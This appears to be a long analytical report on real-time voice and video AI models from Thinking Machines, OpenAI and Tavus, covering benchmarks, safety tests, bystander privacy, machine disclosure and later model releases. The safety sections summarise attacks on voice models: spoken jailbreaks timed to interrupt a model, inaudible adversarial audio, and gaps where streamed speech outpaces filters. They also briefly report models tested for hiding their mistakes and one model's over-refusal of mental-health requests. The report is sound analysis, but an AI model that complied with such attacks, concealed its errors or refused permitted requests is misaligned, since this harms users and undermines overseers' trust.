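Tavus calls Griffin the first model to pass a face-to-face Turing test, in which a machine must convince people that it is human. This is a generous reading of one company's study of one-minute calls. A user might notice repetition or odd answers after ten minutes. It would also help to know how often participants mistake real people on video calls for machines, since being asked the question would presumably lead some to do so.

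Griffin also came first among 15 models on VideoFDB, a benchmark that NVIDIA scored independently. It scored 3.83 out of 5, compared with 2.80 for the next system and 3.92 for real people. *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses 237 clips of two-person conversations from real video calls, covering 11 kinds of nonverbal behaviour. A language model judges separately how well each system perceives signals such as nods and smiles and how well it produces them.

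According to NVIDIA's *VideoFDB* project page, earlier systems tended to fail either by describing the user's appearance instead of having a conversation or by ignoring the video. A model makes the first mistake if it responds to a user who looks upset with "you are wearing a blue shirt."

Griffin's score is close to the human score, but people scored only 3.92 out of 5, so the judge may miss some of what makes human behaviour convincing. The benchmark also tests conversational signals more than knowledge or useful help. Tavus offered Griffin only to trusted testers while it worked on ways to tell people they were talking to a machine.

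### Common ground with the lab's design

GPT-Live has the most in common with the lab's system. In both, a live model manages the timing of the conversation and a slower one reasons and uses tools. Both companies also removed the separate turn detector between hearing and speaking. OpenAI has not published GPT-Live's size or the length of its steps, so it is unclear whether GPT-Live also uses micro-turns. Like the lab's model, Griffin works with live video and produces output in short, regular pieces.

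None of this is evidence that one company copied another, since Kyutai, Sakana AI and others had published the main ideas earlier.

Unlike OpenAI, Thinking Machines had shown a large model that watches live video and uses what it sees to determine when to speak. GPT-Live could keep time and say "mhmm", but it couldn't count push-ups through a camera. Smaller research models such as MiniCPM-o 4.5 and AURA had already combined live video with unprompted speech, but Thinking Machines did this with a 276-billion-parameter model that also handled sound directly. The model scored low on the video tests, and the lab reported those scores itself.

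The comparison with Griffin is less clear. Tavus says Griffin responds to what the user shows it, but the published results cover how natural it seems in a face-to-face conversation, not whether it can count repetitions or say when an action starts. TML-Interaction-Small produces no visual output, so VideoFDB could test how well it reads the user's facial expressions but couldn't test it on producing its own.

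## Safety of a model that listens, watches and interrupts

A live model starts speaking before it has finished composing its answer, so the user hears the first words before any filter can check the whole answer. A filter could hold the speech back until the answer is complete, but the model would then lose its main advantage, a reply time of 0.40 seconds. Many text chatbots also display an answer as they write it, but the problem is milder there because software can delete a sentence from the screen, perhaps before the user has read it.

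Stopping speech partway can also make it more dangerous. If a model is saying "You could stop taking the tablets if your doctor agrees" and a filter cuts it off after "tablets", the user hears the suggestion without the condition. Users can also cut off a warning by accident. If the model leaves the warning until the end of an answer, a user who says "OK, got it" a little early will miss it, because a full-duplex model should stop when interrupted.

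A camera makes requests harder to judge because their meaning can depend on the picture, which a transcript-only filter doesn't process. For example, "How do I get this open?" is harmless if the user is holding a jam jar, but may not be if the camera shows a neighbour's front door.

A live model needs to learn more than how to refuse harmful requests, because it can also do harm by speaking without being asked. For example, it can frighten someone with a false alarm or comment on a person's body in front of others.

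### The lab's refusal training

In its May post, Thinking Machines says it concentrated on making refusals suit speech and hold up over a long conversation.

Thinking Machines Lab wanted spoken refusals to sound natural but be as firm as written ones. It used a text-to-speech model to create spoken training examples on a range of forbidden topics, and included examples to discourage the model from refusing harmless requests.

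For the second, the lab used automated red-teaming, in which a program attacks a model to find its weaknesses. The program generated conversations of many turns, which the lab used to train the model to keep refusing. The lab also tried to keep the model's spoken refusals close to its written ones.

The lab published one safety score. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, TML-Interaction-Small refused 99.0% of requests, and the rival entries refused between 98.0% and 100.0%. All the scores are multiples of 0.5, which would fit a test of 200 requests. If so, the lab's model failed to refuse two requests and the rivals between none and four, so the differences mean little.

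The score is also weak evidence of how the model behaves in live use, because the lab gave it the requests as text. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) groups attacks on audio models into five types, which use the meaning of the words, the speaker's tone or style, a change of language or accent, small alterations to the sound, or the training data. A written test covers the first type and perhaps some changes of language, but it can't show whether a tearful voice would make the model comply, and it doesn't involve the camera.

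The lab's HarmBench score would be better evidence about speech if the model refuses in much the same way in speech and text, but the lab has not published a measurement of that. It has also not published an over-refusal score, and a model that refused everything would score 100% on HarmBench.

Another weakness of synthetic training speech is that text-to-speech voices are usually clear and calm, while a user in trouble may be crying, drunk or whispering to avoid being overheard. The lab doesn't say how much its synthetic speech varied, or whether it tested the refusals on recordings of real people.

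### Attacks through the microphone

A model's refusals can depend on when someone speaks to it. *DuplexJail* (Roh, Chandran and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open full-duplex models, using 720 harmful requests and adding spoken jailbreaks, which are messages intended to make a model ignore its safety training. Some jailbreaks interrupted the model, while others came at the end of the request or after the response.

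In its most effective condition, the attack raised PersonaPlex's rate of harmful responses on one set of requests from about 6.5% to 40.3%. For a version of PersonaPlex with extra reinforcement learning, the rate rose from about 9% to 48.7%. On a second set, taken from HarmBench, the same attack message raised the two rates by only 14.7 and 12.3 percentage points. The researchers had not used the second set to choose the message, so the smaller increases are probably a better guide to how well the attack works on new requests.

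Of the other two models, FLM-Audio became more harmful in some conditions and BayLing-Duplex became less harmful, so interruption does not work reliably against every full-duplex model. The results still show that a developer can miss a serious weakness by testing only complete requests followed by uninterrupted answers.

*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) examines other attacks, which alter the audio in ways designed to be hard for people to hear. They succeeded in 76–92% of trials against an unprotected model similar to Moshi. The attacker had the advantage of knowing the model's internal workings and being able to feed it the altered audio directly. The paper also proposes a defence, but its mathematical guarantee covers only alterations at least 26 decibels weaker than the strong attacks, or at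 most about 1/400 of their energy.

The same researchers give three reasons why a full-duplex model is more exposed to attack than a speech recogniser. It processes everything that reaches an open microphone, an attacker can influence it early in a conversation and exploit that influence later, and it turns sound into speech without a transcript to inspect.

The last reason is only partly true of Moshi, which generates the text of its own speech as it talks, so a filter could read that text. But in long-session tests by Kim and colleagues, the speech of PersonaPlex, which is built on Moshi, hardly matched its text after ten minutes. A developer would therefore need to check the audio as well as the text.

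Neither study tested TML-Interaction-Small. It is much larger than PersonaPlex, and the lab trained it specifically to refuse over many turns, so it may resist these attacks better, but its HarmBench score doesn't show whether it does.

### OpenAI's safeguards and tests

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives much more detail about safety than the lab's post. OpenAI checks both the user's speech and the model's as the conversation goes on. If the system detects something that may be unsafe, it can steer the answer elsewhere, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support as text. In more serious cases it can end the call.

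OpenAI doesn't report how quickly these safeguards act or how often they fail. People usually speak two or three words a second, so a check that takes two seconds could let about five words through unless the system delays the audio. OpenAI's internal and external red-teamers attacked the model with the system-level safeguards switched off, which is a good way to test the model's own training but doesn't measure the safeguards.

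OpenAI used two sets of spoken prompts for its scored tests. The first came from real conversations that users had agreed to share. The second consisted of difficult cases that OpenAI wrote based on its safety policies and converted to synthetic speech. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Category | Real prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
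|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

GPT-Live-1's self-harm score improved on both the synthetic and the real prompts. Its mental health score rose a lot on the synthetic prompts but stayed the same on the real ones. The smaller model for free users, GPT-Live-1 mini, also improved on both subjects, but on real prompts it scored only 0.84 for mental health and 0.92 for self-harm.

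OpenAI chose hard cases, so these figures don't measure how often the models behave safely in ordinary use. OpenAI also built the real set around conversations that Advanced Voice Mode had handled poorly, which favours the new model. Even a model that was no better overall would tend to do better on cases chosen for its predecessor's mistakes.

That makes the fall in the emotional reliance score, from 0.88 to 0.82, more worrying than it looks. OpenAI notes that the drop is not statistically significant. If it used the usual 5% threshold and compared the scores as independent samples, that result implies the category had at most about 270 prompts. A test that small could easily miss a real decline of this size.

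GPT-Live-1 scored higher on emotional reliance with synthetic prompts (0.91) than with real ones. OpenAI explains that real prompts often have longer histories, more ambiguity and users who persist. These differences are also a reason for caution about Thinking Machines' synthetic refusal data, though the lab also trained on long conversations.

OpenAI says it transcribed the real recordings, then generated and evaluated the model's responses. That description doesn't make clear whether GPT-Live heard the original voices or read the transcripts. If it read the transcripts, only the synthetic set tested its reaction to sound. OpenAI also doesn't describe a scored test in which a user talks over a refusal, a situation that Roh and colleagues found could matter a great deal.

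Delegating work to a background model complicates safety further. OpenAI ran its tests with the background model available, and says delegated work reflects that model's safety training. But developers can pair GPT-Live with another company's model, which may have weaker safeguards. Thinking Machines' background model is unidentified, so outsiders can't tell what protection it adds.

### Worse results for GPT-Live-1.1

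According to the Belarusian technology site kv.by, OpenAI found that the ChatGPT version of GPT-Live-1.1 was about as safe as its predecessor overall but did worse on mental health, emotional reliance, violence, and what the site calls sensitive content (probably OpenAI's "sexual" category).

The site doesn't give the scores. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, which relies on an analysis by the website i-SCOOP, calls the four declines significant and reports that the developer version improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories. Because the two versions share a name, a company that reads only the ChatGPT results could underestimate the safety of the developer version it is buying, and a ChatGPT user who reads only the developer results could overestimate the safety of the version in ChatGPT.

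OpenAI said it would investigate the causes and try to improve the results in later releases. The emotional reliance result deserves the most attention, because the first GPT-Live had already scored lower than Advanced Voice Mode on real prompts. OpenAI designed both releases to make conversation more natural, which could encourage some users to depend on the voice. These tests evaluate the model's responses, so they don't measure whether users became more attached.

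OpenAI also tested whether the models hid their mistakes. According to kv.by, GPT-Live-1.1 admitted problems in programming tasks more often than its predecessor, but did worse when it had no internet access. The smaller model, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards added to the public versions.

Emotional reliance could do the most harm in long conversations. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises an October report in The Wall Street Journal that linked at least seven suicides to extended ChatGPT conversations in the previous year. These links don't establish that the chatbot caused the deaths. OpenAI has since reported that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model, though these figures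 are not specific to voice.

In a long voice call, the model may also lose track of earlier warning signs. If a user mentioned suicidal thoughts an hour earlier and OpenAI's shortened version of the conversation leaves that out, a later question about medicines may look routine. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a compressed model forgot most of the facts it had heard, which suggests that developers should check for this problem directly.

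### People near the camera and microphone

A user can agree to share a conversation with the model, but the microphone also picks up people who haven't agreed, such as a flatmate talking in the kitchen. Full-Duplex-Bench rewards models for ignoring background speech, but a model must process that speech before it can ignore it, and can keep the bystander's words in its context even if it stays silent.

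Thinking Machines' background model receives the full conversation, so a request to look up a train could also send it part of a flatmate's overheard phone call, unless the system removes that part first. The lab has not said whether it does. Video would add faces, documents and the inside of people's homes. GPT-Live launched without live video, so its users faced less of this risk.

OpenAI checks that users have given permission before using their recordings in its safety tests, and takes steps to remove personal details. It doesn't describe a check for other people whose voices are in the recordings. Its "personal data" scores measure how the model responds to requests, so they don't cover what the microphone picks up.

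This is more serious if an assistant can recognise voices, because it could tell a user who was speaking in the next room, or guess at a stranger's health or background from the way they talk. OpenAI's red-teamers tested both speaker identification and the detection of sensitive traits. OpenAI says later testing confirmed that its fixes for the problems they found were robust, but it gives no figures for either.

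Always-on assistants are also moving into public places. Diario TI lists shops, reception desks and kiosks as uses for GPT-Live's standby mode. Standby should reduce how much speech the model processes, but the system still has to listen for a voice, so a passer-by can wake it without knowing it is there.

A visible light and a mute button would help people in the room, though not someone on the other end of a phone. Processing sound on the user's device would keep it off a company's servers. MiniCPM-o 4.5 is small enough to run this way, but a model with 276 billion parameters is too large for a phone or an ordinary laptop.

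### Knowing that the speaker is a machine

Long pauses and rigid turns made it obvious that older voice assistants were machines. A full-duplex model removes those clues when it says "mhm" at the right moment or stops as soon as someone objects. In Tavus's study of one-minute calls, almost half the participants thought Griffin was a real person.

Tavus is right to hold Griffin back until it has a way to tell people what they are talking to, but this will do little once other companies sell similar systems. A label on the screen works for video calls, but telephone callers need to hear a statement, and anyone who joins later will have missed it. Businesses may also be tempted to leave the statement out if people hang up when they hear it.

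Copying a particular person's voice is a separate danger. In ChatGPT, GPT-Live has nine preset voices, and *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that safeguards block it from mimicking real people. OpenAI's red-teamers found that the model followed its rules on voice cloning and impersonation without further work. Two months later, OpenAI offered developers custom voices and telephone support. These features let a business choose a voice its customers will recognise, but they also make it more important to tell people who answer the phone that the caller is not human.

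## The promised release and the lab's later models

In its May announcement, Thinking Machines promised to open a limited research preview "in the coming months" to collect feedback, with a wider release later in 2026. It also planned to release larger models the same year. OpenAI put GPT-Live into ChatGPT within two months of the announcement.

### Reports of early access

Some coverage suggested that outsiders could already use the model in May. TestingCatalog reported that a limited group of researchers had access. Semafor's *Thinking Machines previews ‘interaction models’* said the models had "launched in research preview", and The Decoder wrote that the lab had released a research preview.

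The lab's wording made this confusion easy. Its post opens by announcing a research preview "today", meaning the videos and test results, and ends by saying that the lab will open a research preview later. The post is better evidence than the news reports, and it describes outside access as still to come. TestingCatalog probably mixed up the two previews, unless it meant the lab's own researchers.

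### No sign of a release by December

Murati gave another of the company's own demonstrations of the interaction models on 4 June, when she spoke to Bloomberg in San Francisco. The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) calls this her first major media appearance since she left OpenAI.

Searches of the web, news and research papers up to 6 December 2026 found no announcement that the preview had opened and no hands-on account by anyone outside the lab. In November the lab's website listed "Interaction" among its models but linked it only to the May post. The entries for two later models, Inkling and Inkling 2 Small, linked to release announcements.

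The lab may not have broken its promise. It could have run a small preview privately, especially if the participants agreed not to discuss it. "In the coming months" sets no deadline, and the lab still had until the end of December for the wider release. But nearly seven months had passed, and if the preview had not yet opened, the lab would have had less than four weeks to collect feedback and act on it. A delay into 2027 looked likely.

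### The interactivity grants

The people most likely to have used the model by then were the recipients of the research grants that the lab announced on 19 May, each worth $100,000 plus $25,000 in Tinker credit. Thinking Machines Lab suggested four questions, but accepted proposals on anything that would advance interactivity:

- How can researchers test real-time interaction in real use?
- How can a system detect dangerous requests and behaviour across speech, video and text, and respond in time?
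- How can a model explain complicated results by generating diagrams or web pages?
- How can people follow a long task while an agent works on it, and steer the agent live?

The last question is the closest to the lab's case for keeping people involved.

The lab set a 19 June deadline for grant proposals and planned to review them within a week. Its *Interactivity Research Grants* says the lab would then work with recipients for up to six months, "providing model access and support", but does not specify which models. Projects that started in July could run into January 2027, so the lack of published results by early December is not surprising. The lab's terms allow it to publish the recipients' names, but no list had been found by then.

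The selection criteria were sensible. For proposed tests, the lab asked whether the measurements capture the ability they were meant to measure. It is fair to ask the same about the lab's own average on Full-Duplex-Bench version 1.5.

The terms are less favourable to independent testing. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Interactivity Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), recipients own their research and must use an open licence if they publish it. But they need the lab's written approval before publishing anything that uses its materials or mentions the lab. The terms do not specify grounds for refusal or a deadline for the lab's answer.

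A recipient who found that TML-Interaction-Small talked through most pauses could not publish the result without the lab's permission. The lab has an obvious interest in checking papers for confidential details, but readers of a favourable result could not know whether it had held back unfavourable ones. This is hard to reconcile with the lab's call for "independent, fair evaluations". Recipients could avoid this restriction by testing only other companies' models and leaving the lab out of the paper, and an institution that signs a separate agreement with the lab might get better terms. The lab also excluded government employees outside academia, which would rule out staff of public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

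Thinking Machines Lab's next programme, launched in August and described in *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credit for safety research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### The models it did release

By then the lab had open-weight models of its own:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Parameters, total / active | Input | Output | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
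| TML-Interaction-Small | Announced 11 May | 276 billion / 12 billion | Text, sound, video | Text, speech | No public access found |
| Inkling | Released 15 July | 975 billion / 41 billion | Text, images, sound | Text | Open weights |
| Inkling-Small | Released 30 July | 276 billion / 12 billion | Text, images, sound | Text | Open weights |
| Inkling 2 Small | Released 5 November | 594 billion / 17 billion | Text, images | Text | Tinker at first, with open weights to follow |

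News outlets disagreed about which model was the lab's first. The Decoder called the interaction model the first in May, and Axios called Inkling the first in July. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* then counted Inkling-Small as the second, which leaves out the interaction model. The headline of Ghaffary (2026), *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, is more exact, because Inkling was the lab's first model that the public could use. Thinking Machines Lab calls Inkling its first open-weights model, and its *Inkling* (2026) says the lab had "previewed" the interaction model.

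Inkling also makes it harder to say whether the lab kept its promise of larger models. In a literal sense, the lab kept it in July, because Inkling has three and a half times as many parameters as TML-Interaction-Small. But the promise came straight after a sentence saying larger models were too slow for live conversation, so most readers would have expected larger interaction models. Inkling accepts recorded audio but responds only in text.

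Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) could add to the confusion because it offers a real-time voice and image demonstration of Inkling-Small. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, built the demonstration itself. Inkling-Small produces only text, so another program has to turn its answers into speech, much as in ChatGPT's original voice feature.

### Parts in common

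Inkling takes in images with an hMLP and sound with dMel, much as the interaction model does. Its image patches are also 40 by 40 pixels, and its hMLP has four layers, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Complete Guide to Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026).

Hugging Face adds that Inkling processes sound in 100 ms pieces. If the interaction model does the same, each 200 ms micro-turn contains two pieces, and the model processes ten sound embeddings per second, compared with 40 at Apple's original settings.

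The lab also trained Inkling on video and gave its image component a way to represent time, but did not formally test its understanding of video. Inkling has no equivalent of the flow head, which produces the interaction model's speech, and none of its published descriptions mention micro-turns.

Inkling-Small resembles TML-Interaction-Small even more closely. The two have the same total and active parameter counts to the nearest billion, and Inkling-Small has the same architecture as Inkling. The lab may have pretrained one model and developed it into both, or used one design for two separate training runs. The lab said in its May post that it trained the interaction model from scratch, including its input and output components. This fits separate training runs slightly better, but Inkling-Small could still have started from the same training and dropped the speech output. The lab has not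 said whether the two models share any weights.

If they do, their scores give a rough idea of how much live conversation lowers performance. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small scored 54.9% on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests memory and instruction-following in spoken conversations. The interaction model scored 43.4%. The 11.5-point gap is probably an upper estimate of how much speaking live lowers the score, because Inkling-Small can reason at length before it answers, doesn't have to speak, and may also have benefited from further training after May.

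The card also recommends keeping recordings under two minutes for the best results, while Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) allows up to 20 minutes for the larger model. Advice about recordings may not apply to a model trained on live sessions, but it is still a reason to ask how well a 276-billion-parameter model follows an hour of continuous sound.

Inkling-Small scored 98.4% on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, but 71.6% on the adversarial part of another test, FORTRESS. The lab acknowledges that the model sometimes complies when a harmful request is indirect or framed as role-play. The interaction model may have a similar weakness that its HarmBench score doesn't show. The lab says it checked whether Inkling-Small behaved consistently across text, sound and images, which would be even more useful to check in a model that people talk to.

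Inkling-Small's computing requirements suggest what running a public release of the interaction model might involve. At full precision, Inkling-Small needs at least 600 GB of graphics memory. A compressed version needs 180 GB, which fits on one NVIDIA B300 processor but is far beyond a home computer. Hugging Face rents out a suitable eight-processor server for $22 an hour. OpenAI charges $3 an hour for GPT-Live-1, excluding the background model. At that price, a company that rented such a server for an interaction model would need at least eight simultaneous conversations to cover its costs. The lab could probably run the model for less with its own hardware and software.

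### Inkling 2 Small and the turn to agents

The lab's November model looks less like an interaction model than its predecessors did. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports that the model has no audio support. The lab trained it by reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, and says the model checks its own work without being asked. The lab admits that it has not fully optimised the model for conversation. The model's answers can be wordy and badly formatted, and it is overly sensitive to some requests about mental health and safety.

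This is close to the kind of development that the lab had criticised in May, when it complained in its grant announcement that current agents are built to carry out long tasks on their own "without incorporating human feedback". In describing how the lab trained Inkling 2 Small, the Tribune mentions automatic evaluators that judged the model's methods as well as whether its code worked, but no training with people who interrupt or change their minds. The lab did try early versions on developers' real tasks under the name Fledge-Alpha, so people had some part in testing it.

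In the May post, however, the lab also called agentic intelligence essential and said it had only begun to explore how background agents could work with the interaction model. A model that can code for hours and check the result would be a useful partner for a live model. Its poor conversational style would matter less in that role, because the interaction model talks to the user, but its tendency to choose the wrong tool when many are available would matter more.

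Inkling 2 Small, the November model, doesn't take audio, but it could still serve as a background model if it were given a transcript of the conversation, as the text models in KAME and NVIDIA's system are. The July models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, could take the sound directly, so they suit the job better in this respect.

The lab has not announced that any of the three models serves as the background model. There is also no evidence that it used one of them in May, before it had released a general-purpose model. Axios reports that the lab used data generated by other developers' open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the final stage of Inkling's training. The lab was therefore willing to build on outside models, and the background model in May could have been one.

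Inkling 2 Small fits the plan in the May post, but it is weak evidence that the lab was carrying out the part about collaboration, because any company that wanted to sell a good coding model would have trained something similar. Stronger evidence would be a system in which a user talks to the interaction model while Inkling 2 Small works, changes the task halfway through, and gets what they asked for.

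Business reasons may explain the order of the releases better than a change of mind. Axios describes the lab as focused on customisation, which it could already sell through Tinker. A Tinker customer can adapt a text model with written examples, which many companies have. Adapting a live model would probably require recordings that keep each speaker separate and preserve the timing of every pause and interruption, which few companies are likely to have.
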